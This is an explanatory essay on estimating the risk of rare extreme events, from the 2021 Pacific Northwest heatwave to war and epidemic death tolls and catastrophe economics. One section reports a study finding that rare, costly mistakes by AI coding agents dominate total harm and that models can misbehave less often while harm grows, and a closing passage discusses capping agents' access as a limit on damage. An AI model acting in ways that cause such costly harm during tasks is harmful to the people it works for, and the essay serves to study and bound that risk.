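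Short records also tend to make extremes look rarer than they are. An event with a return period of 1,000 years is missing from 93% of 71-year records, and the tail fitted without it often ends at too low a value. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of a short observational record*, tested the standard method on climate simulations and synthetic data. The method generally underestimated very high temperatures and overestimated the return periods of rare heatwaves, and these biases had grown in recent decades as the climate warmed. In earlier tests by Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2022), temperatures exceeded the estimated upper limit in a large fraction of cases. Exceeding such a limit is therefore weak evidence of a new physical mechanism.

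Weather forecasters predicted the extreme heat several days ahead. They knew the state of the atmosphere that week, whereas the statistical fit used only past yearly maxima and global temperature.

### Later estimates and their disagreements

Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. One left out the 2021 value but required the fitted distribution to allow it, which moved ξ to about −0.2 and made the fit to earlier years noticeably worse. The other treated 2021 as an ordinary data point. They used this second fit for their main estimate, while admitting that none of the three was fully satisfactory.

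Other studies used different data or methods. *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* (Miralles and Davison, 2023) reanalysed the yearly maximum temperatures at Portland's airport. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fitted a generalized Pareto tail to Portland's summer temperatures. *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?* (2022) looked for comparable events in a large set of climate simulations.

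| Analysis | Estimated return period |
|---|---|
| Regional average, 2021 left out (Philip and colleagues) | Infinite |
| Regional average, 2021 left out but required to be possible | Over 10,000 years |
| Regional average, 2021 included | About 1,000 years, at least 100 |
| Portland, yearly maxima with 2021 included (Miralles and Davison) | 736 years (147 to 5,744) |
| Portland, Pareto tail (*When record breaking heat waves should not surprise*) | 300 to 1,000 years |
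| Climate simulations, more than 4.5σ above average (*How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?*) | About 100,000 years |

The estimates describe different quantities, so they need not match exactly. But the two kinds of fit for Portland give different tail shapes. The Pareto fit has a heavy tail, while the fit to yearly maxima without 2021 has a finite upper limit below the 2021 temperature. In theory, the shape parameter ξ should be the same for both, so the city's record seems too short to establish whether ξ is positive or negative.

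The Pareto study and Philip and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. The Pareto study rejects the claim that the heatwave was "virtually impossible", but Philip and colleagues applied that phrase to a climate without human influence. For the current climate, they estimated a return period of 1,000 years, which is at the upper end of the Pareto study's range. They also estimated that warming had made the event at least 150 times more likely. *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, which used a weather model able to simulate the heatwave, estimates that warming made it at least 8 times more likely, with a range of 2 to 50.

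A more basic question is whether 2021 belongs in the same distribution as earlier years. Philip and colleagues considered whether the heatwave was very bad luck or whether feedbacks amplified the heat in a way that earlier heatwaves did not reveal. Lucarini (2023) found that the event was an unlikely but possible result of natural variability, and that climate change made it much more probable. UCLA's *Are extreme heat waves happening more than expected?* reports no sign that hot early-summer days had been warming faster than average ones. Both results favour bad luck but do not rule out an unusual feedback in 2021.

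*Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) cites a contrary finding that adding the 2021 data lowered the p-values of goodness-of-fit tests from generally above 0.2 to below 0.05 at many stations. This is weak evidence for a different distribution, because the researchers ran the tests on these records after seeing the outlier.

When Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 438 US stations using data up to 2020, the 2021 temperature exceeded the estimated limit at 38% of them. Their solution was a model that pooled information across nearby stations and allowed the same heatwave to affect several of them, which reduced this to 3.4%. Some of the improvement relied on hindsight, because the model used a drought index for the summer of 2021 that was calculated partly from that summer's temperatures. The figure was 9.4% before the researchers added data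 on urban growth. A limit above the observed temperature shows only that the model gave the event some probability, not that the probability was right.

### Correcting for when the analysis began

Researchers studied the 2021 heatwave because it was extreme, so the last value in their data was not a random draw. Treating it as one tends to make the event look too common, and leaving it out tends to make the event look too rare.

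*Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) proposes adjusting the fit for what prompted the analysis. If analysts would have waited until a value first exceeded a level c, every earlier value had to fall below c and the last had to exceed it. The method therefore divides the probability density of each earlier value by F(c), the probability of falling below c, and that of the last value by 1 − F(c). This correction raised Miralles and Davison's estimated return period for Portland from 736 to 1,830 years, with a 95% interval from 183 to 16,987, and the estimate for the rain that caused deadly floods in Vargas, Venezuela, in 1999 from 464 to 882 years.

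Analysts usually have to guess c afterwards. Miralles and Davison set c for Vargas at the 100-year level estimated from the first two decades of data, while *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) used 282 mm, the largest two-day total previously reported. Even with a suitable correction, the estimated return period remains very uncertain. In Miralles and Davison's simulations, an event with a true return period of 1,000 years could easily get an estimate from 250 to 4,000 years. They advise against giving a return period for the event that prompted a study, unless it is essential.

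### Correcting for the number of places and periods

An event that is rare in one place may be common somewhere. If an event has a return period of m years in each of S independent places, the return period for at least one of them is

1/[1 − (1 − 1/m)^S],

or about m/S when m is large. With 20 places, a 1,000-year event occurs somewhere about every 50 years. Over T years, the expected number of such events is S × T/m. In 100 independent regions over 50 years, that is five 1,000-year events, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. A 100,000-year event would still have only a 5% chance of occurring. Whether the 2021 heatwave should surprise anyone who watches the whole world therefore depends on which estimate in the table is right.

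Nearby places often share the same weather, so S should be the effective number of independent places. Miralles and Davison estimated that the Indian cities of Jodhpur and Bikaner count as 1.43 places for extreme heat. A temperature expected once in 51 years at one named city is therefore expected about once in 36 years in at least one of the two. Analysts may also be looking for extreme rain, wind and cold, or heat over several days, and they rarely know how many possibilities would have caught their attention, but they can try several plausible values of S. No plausible value would make a 25σ loss credible under the Gaussian model of August 2007, because a million independent funds observed for a century would have a chance of about 1 in 10¹²⁷ of producing one.

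The effect of selection on the Bayesian calculation depends on whether all the series share one error distribution or each has its own. Suppose there are 1,000 independent series of 1,000 errors each. If all share the same unknown distribution, the chance of a 5σ error somewhere is 44% under the Gaussian, so learning that one occurred raises the probability of the Student-t only from 1% to 2.3%. But if each series has its own 1% chance of following the Student-t, about ten series do on average, and nearly all of those contain a 5σ error. On average, fewer than one of the Gaussian series does. A series chosen because of its 5σ error therefore still has a 94% chance of following the Student-t.

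Researchers can also choose cases by a fixed rule rather than by notoriety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* argues that studies prompted by notable disasters give a biased picture as a group. Risser (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, used such a rule to select 1,541 extreme temperatures from 7,992 stations worldwide, after screening out likely measurement errors. These temperatures made up about one in 400 of all the yearly maxima, but more than 300 of them occurred in 1936, so the number of independent events was much smaller than 1,541.

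With separate fits for each station, only 16% of these temperatures were very likely (at least 90% probable) to lie below the estimated limit, compared with 86% with the full spatial model. The test was harder than real forecasting because the fits excluded all the selected extremes, even those that had occurred before the one being tested. This would have made the fitted tails too light, so single-station fits probably fail less often in practice than they did in this test.

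## Estimating the risk of catastrophes with few precedents

A government deciding how much to spend on pandemic defences has to consider events that have happened only a few times, or never. It would normally compare the cost of protection with the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one kind of accident kills 1,000 people every year and another kills 10 million people once in 1,000 years on average. The second has ten times the expected loss, 10,000 deaths a year, but a 100-year record has a 90% chance of containing no examples.

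### The tail exponent and expected loss

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. If L is the smallest loss it covers, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(L/x)^α,

where α, the tail exponent, is 1/ξ, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by 10^α. Losses between 10 and 100 million therefore contribute 10^(1 − α) times as much to the expected loss as losses between 1 and 10 million. With α = 2, each tenfold band adds a tenth as much as the one below it, and the total soon settles. With α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and with α below 1, each adds more than the last. The mean is αL/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

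| Tail exponent α | Share of expected loss from the worst 1 in 100 events | Share from the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% |
| 1 or less | mean is infinite | mean is infinite |

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α = 1.1, the largest 1 in 1,000 events account for more than half of the expected loss. A record of 100 events will probably contain none of them, so its average will usually be too low. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends calculating the mean from an estimate of α instead, because that estimate is less noisy than the observed average. This is sound if the tail is Pareto, but the mean is very sensitive to α near 1. If L is the minimum loss, the mean is 6L when α = 1.2, 11L when α = 1.1 and 21L when α = 1.05.

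### The cost of coding agents' mistakes

Recent data on AI agents show how much can depend on the tail a forecaster assumes. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026) estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the total cost, and the costliest 1% for 20%. Preventing every mistake in the other 90% of sessions would cut the total by only 43%. Scheurer and colleagues warn that AI models can misbehave less often while the total harm grows, because training and testing mostly target common failures that do little damage.

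A Pareto distribution and a Pareto with a cutoff, beyond which the probabilities fall much faster, described the costs best. An exponential distribution fitted much worse. With 10,000 times as many sessions, or 254 million, the most expensive session would typically cost about $10,000 under the Pareto with a cutoff and about $760,000 under the plain Pareto.

In an exact Pareto distribution, the top 1% would have a share of 0.57², or 32%, rather than 20%. Either a cutoff or costs that follow a Pareto distribution only in their upper range would produce such a gap. Determining which explanation is right would require data from sessions that have not happened yet.

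### Deaths in wars and epidemics

Records of wars and epidemics are longer but much less reliable. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties and fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the 331 with more than 25,000. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counted only battle deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, used 72 outbreaks from 429 BC to COVID-19, 25 of which killed more than about 200,000 people.

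*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) covers several databases, including one of civil and interstate wars. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) uses smaller epidemics, with a tail that starts at 300 deaths. Some of these works report ξ and others report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so the table lists them all converted to α.

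| Deaths | Source | Tail exponent α (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths, wars between states | Clauset | 0.53 (0.07) |
| Wars of all kinds, 1816–2007 | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.63 (0.03) |
| Armed conflicts since AD 1 | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 (0.05) |
| Disasters of all kinds | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.48 (0.03) |
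| Large epidemics since 429 BC | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 (0.20) |
| Epidemics, 1960–2015 | *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* | 1.05 (0.08) |

All of these values except the last imply an infinite mean if the fitted tail continues forever. The last is too close to 1 to tell whether the mean is infinite.

Historical death tolls are often guesses. Cirillo and Taleb give 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, but say the true figure could be a tenth of that. When they resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, ξ almost never fell to 1 or below, so the heavy tail does not depend on a few doubtful entries. Resampling cannot test whether the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest war on record.

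### A physical limit on the loss

No war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean has to be finite. Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into the estimate by transforming each death toll y into

z = L − H log[(H − y)/(H − L)],

where H is the world population and L the lower threshold. This barely changes the tolls that have occurred. With H at 7.2 billion, 73 million deaths become 73.4 million, but 7.1 billion deaths become about 31 billion, and the largest possible toll becomes infinite. They fit the Pareto tail to the transformed values, convert it back and calculate what they call the shadow mean, the average implied by the fitted tail and the limit together.

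For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people (after scaling every toll up to today's population), the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. The exact value of the limit H matters little, since raising it from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million.

For epidemics above the threshold of 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. Their shadow mean seems too low by their own estimates. The formula gives 20.1 million with the smaller scale parameter they derive for the whole set of epidemics, but about 57 million with the scale they estimated for excesses over the threshold. About seven-eighths of that higher figure comes from epidemics that kill more than 150 million people, and no epidemic in the record killed that many.

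The limit makes the mean finite, but the estimate is still imprecise. If the scale stays the same, lowering ξ by one standard error reduces the mean from 57 million to 14 million, and raising it by one standard error increases the mean to 147 million.

### Power law or log-normal

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and disputed the Pareto tail. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll is Gaussian, fitted the whole record well. This distribution has a heavy tail but a finite mean. The Pareto fitted comparably well only for the 21 largest epidemics. Its exponent, α, also rose as Corral raised the threshold, as it would if the data were log-normal. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reports that the apparent α eventually exceeds 1, which contradicts an infinite mean.

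Corral is right that 72 epidemics cannot establish a power law, but the choice of distribution matters less than the dispute suggests. Under Corral's log-normal, 1.6% of epidemics in the collection's size range would kill more than 100 million people, compared with 1.7% under Cirillo and Taleb's fit. Above 1 billion deaths, the figures are 0.25% and 0.38%. The log-normal's mean is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the recorded average of 4.9 million, and more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. So the log-normal needs an upper limit too, and using it does not justify trusting the recorded average.

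### Whether large wars have become rarer

A fitted tail also assumes that the process has not changed, which is contested for wars. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths occurred once every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939, but only five occurred between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years. Some scholars call the later period the "long peace". Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. Clauset calculated that the long peace would have to continue for about a century after 2003 to become statistically significant.

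Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend. In their data, conflicts with at least 5 million casualties began on average 93 years apart. If they occur at random at that rate, the probability of going 60 years without one is 52%.

Other analyses did find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes one that dated it to about 1950. *Pi-Change* (2026), which presents a method for finding such breaks, also provides evidence that large conflicts became less deadly. Its analysis assumed that 1914 and 1939 were likely dates for a change, so this evidence is weaker than it would have been without that assumption.

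These findings are compatible if the change was moderate, which Clauset's data cannot rule out. Clauset puts the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) at 43% per century if nothing has changed. One of the 95 recorded wars was that large, and about 52 wars start in a century, so simple counting puts the chance of at least one at 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42%. Halving the rate would reduce this to 24%. With the rate unchanged, the fitted Pareto tail gives 37%, and moving its exponent by up to one standard error gives between 23% and 55%.

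Research on how wars grow gives some support for extrapolating. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for conflicts since 1946. In civil wars, a tenfold or hundredfold increase was about as likely as a decrease by the same factor. A model that multiplies deaths by such factors year after year reproduced the sizes of civil wars and, with more intense fighting, those of interstate wars over two centuries. Models without escalation produced too few very large wars. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while interstate wars remained at risk of further escalation. The finding for interstate wars is less certain because only 18 of them lasted long enough to provide data.

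### When the argument itself may be wrong

For some catastrophes there is no record to fit, and the estimate comes from a theoretical argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is conditional on the argument being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

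Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a probability of one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure. Lowering the report's estimate further would barely change this total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist discussing the danger of black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. By the same reasoning, nearly all the remaining risk lies in the possibility that the physics is wrong.

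The same formula applies to the earlier mixture of 99% Gaussian and 1% Student-t errors, which made a 5σ error 57 times as likely. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, since a small chance of a flaw might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues argue that 1 in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is seriously flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The safety analysis for an earlier American collider had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being unsound. Serious mistakes also occur in physics when lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because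 they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

The weak point is that nobody has much idea how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails, as Ord and colleagues admit. If that probability is one in a million, the total risk in the example is two in a billion, but if it is 1 in 10, the total is 1 in 10,000. A flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean the risk is high. The American collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case used Earth's survival so far as evidence, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

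Taken too far, this reasoning would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply doesn't apply to new technologies that have a conceivable mechanism for causing a catastrophe, and someone still has to judge how likely that catastrophe is.

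Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk that a flaw undermines the conclusion. The main black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons for safety. The first was that black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged ones produced by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars would rule out any that could consume Earth quickly. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and their flaws are independent, both fail once in a million cases. But if a tenth of the flaws come from a shared mistake, both fail about once in 10,000. Agreement between arguments therefore provides the most assurance when they rest on different theories and data.

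### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Ord and colleagues' formula requires someone to choose the probability that a model is wrong. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about a model's parameters produces a heavy tail by itself, and that this tail can dominate a cost-benefit comparison. His example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Averaging 22 studies gave about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C.

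Feedbacks stretch this tail. In a standard simplified formula,

warming = 1.2°C/(1 − g),

where g measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to g = 0.83 and one of 10°C to g = 0.88. Weitzman added 0.067 to g for gases released by thawing soils and similar sources, which raised the 7°C to 11.5°C and the 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman then assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, while calling such figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range for climate sensitivity, so these numbers now look too high.

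The economic part of the argument is that a given loss does more harm when people have less. Suppose welfare is −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of its present level. The table shows the sure loss that would be as bad as a 1% chance of disaster.

| Consumption lost in the disaster | Certain loss that is equally bad |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

The probability is the same in every row, so the answer depends on how bad the worst case is. Weitzman's theorem describes the limiting case. When the variance of a Gaussian forecast has to be estimated from limited data, the forecast becomes a Student-t, as in Student's problem. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption has such a distribution, with three degrees of freedom. A fall of 20 or more units in the logarithm is then about an eighth as likely as a fall of 10 or more, but with this welfare function a fall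 of 20 is about 22,000 times as harmful as one of 10. The expected harm is therefore infinite, however small the chance of a severe fall. Under a Gaussian with known variance, the probability falls fast enough to keep the expected harm finite.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by limiting how much society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, but the answer depends on the limit chosen. Ignoring outcomes beyond some cut-off does not help, because the answer keeps changing as the cut-off moves.

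### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics but argues that expected harm is infinite only under very restrictive conditions. A heavy tail alone is not enough, because the result also depends on aversion to risk. Suppose that, near zero consumption, the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means more risk of ruin, and welfare falls like −c^(1 − η), where a larger η means stronger aversion to risk. The expected harm is finite if k + 2 is greater than η. For example, it is finite with k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, but infinite with k = 1 and η = 3.5.

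Nordhaus also objects to a welfare function without a lower limit because it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10 to the power of minus one million. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much. Nordhaus adds that evidence about ancient climates puts an upper bound on climate sensitivity, and that the distribution of past economic disasters does not have a heavy enough tail for the theorem to apply.

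Another objection is that the choice between policies depends on how much each one reduces the risk of extreme losses. If no affordable policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts add to the expected loss under every policy but do not affect the choice between them.

Nordhaus calls tail dominance strong if the best policy keeps changing as planners consider ever rarer events, and weak if the policy eventually stops changing but rare events still affect it greatly. The objections are persuasive against the strong form for climate change, but they do not refute the weak form, as the table of equivalent losses illustrates. Weitzman (2011) replied that the basic ideas mattered more than the technicalities. The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz have continued the criticism, telling The Intercept that Nordhaus's work does not properly account for extreme risk and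 that nobody should pretend to know the probabilities.

### Experts' forecasts of catastrophe

Another approach is to ask people with relevant knowledge or good forecasting records. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on earlier, mostly short-term questions. The median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2100 a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

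The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower figures seriously, but it is weak evidence at such low probabilities. Suppose a forecaster has given a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and none has happened. By the rule of three, the true average rate could still be as high as 3%. Questions about elections or prices also have many precedents and resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Forecasters have neither advantage when estimating the risk of extinction, so they may be less well calibrated on it.

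When a method for estimating the risk of catastrophes also predicts how often smaller disasters of the same kind will occur, Ord and colleagues suggest comparing those predictions with the record as a partial test. If a pandemic model gets the frequency of ordinary outbreaks wrong, it deserves less trust. The test is only partial because a model that predicts ordinary outbreaks well may still leave out whatever makes the worst ones different.

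### Decisions when the tail is unknown

The simplest response to an unknown tail is to calculate the answer under several plausible tail models and publish the range, which shows where the choice of model matters. For epidemics above 100 million deaths, the log-normal and the Pareto almost agree, while for Apollo's coding agents the two curves differ by a factor of 76. Averaging the models hides such differences. Someone who gave the plain Pareto a 10% chance and the cutoff Pareto 90% would get an average of $85,000 for the costliest session, almost all of it from the less likely model. A range does not determine which policy to choose, and it includes only the models that someone thought of.

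Stress scenarios let a bank or government check whether it could cope with a severe event without estimating the event's probability. The difficulty is choosing the event. Mercure and Baricuatro (2026), in *Transition risks are also fat-tailed*, criticise financial scenarios that reduce the risks of moving away from fossil fuels to a sudden rise in the price of carbon. They argue that actual price shocks come from competing technologies and armed conflict over fuel supplies. They also see a conflict of interest when data providers consult paying clients about which risks are plausible, and propose building scenarios from data instead. That would reduce the bias, but data can still leave out mechanisms that have not yet operated. Central bank researchers have proposed assigning weights to scenarios, though this brings back the problem of unknown probabilities.

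A safety margin protects against a somewhat larger event than the one planned for. Cirillo and Taleb recommend planning for maxima rather than averages, as Dutch engineers did when they used extreme value theory to set the height of dykes. The size of the margin needed depends on the tail. To reduce the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a design has to withstand a load 1.2 times as large if loads are Gaussian with a mean of zero, 2.2 times as large if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, and 46 times as large if α = 0.6. Margins therefore suit floods better than wars or pandemics, which have heavier tails.

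For the most severe threats, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) proposes that the larger the potential loss, the less evidence should be needed to take a warning seriously. It compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, also without large statistical trials to draw on. One objection is that anyone could then demand action by describing a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. This defends the rule for AI but leaves open how to treat threats whose claimed probability is tiny.

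A cap on exposure limits the possible loss. Suppose losses start at $1 million and follow a Pareto distribution, but nobody knows whether α is 0.6 or 1.5. If a contract limits each loss to $10 billion, the expected loss per event is $98 million in the first case and $3 million in the second. Lowering the limit to $100 million reduces these figures to $14 million and $2.8 million. The lower limit reduces the expected loss more when the tail is heavier, so the ratio between the two estimates falls from 33 to 5.

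Apollo's two curves would also give almost the same worst case if no agent had the access or budget to do more than $10,000 of damage in a session. Such a cap works only if it holds when everything else fails, so Ord and colleagues' formula should also include the chance that the cap fails. Governments cannot cap the damage from wars and epidemics by contract. They can only try to lower the maximum damage by physical means, such as keeping fewer weapons or stopping an outbreak before it spreads between continents.
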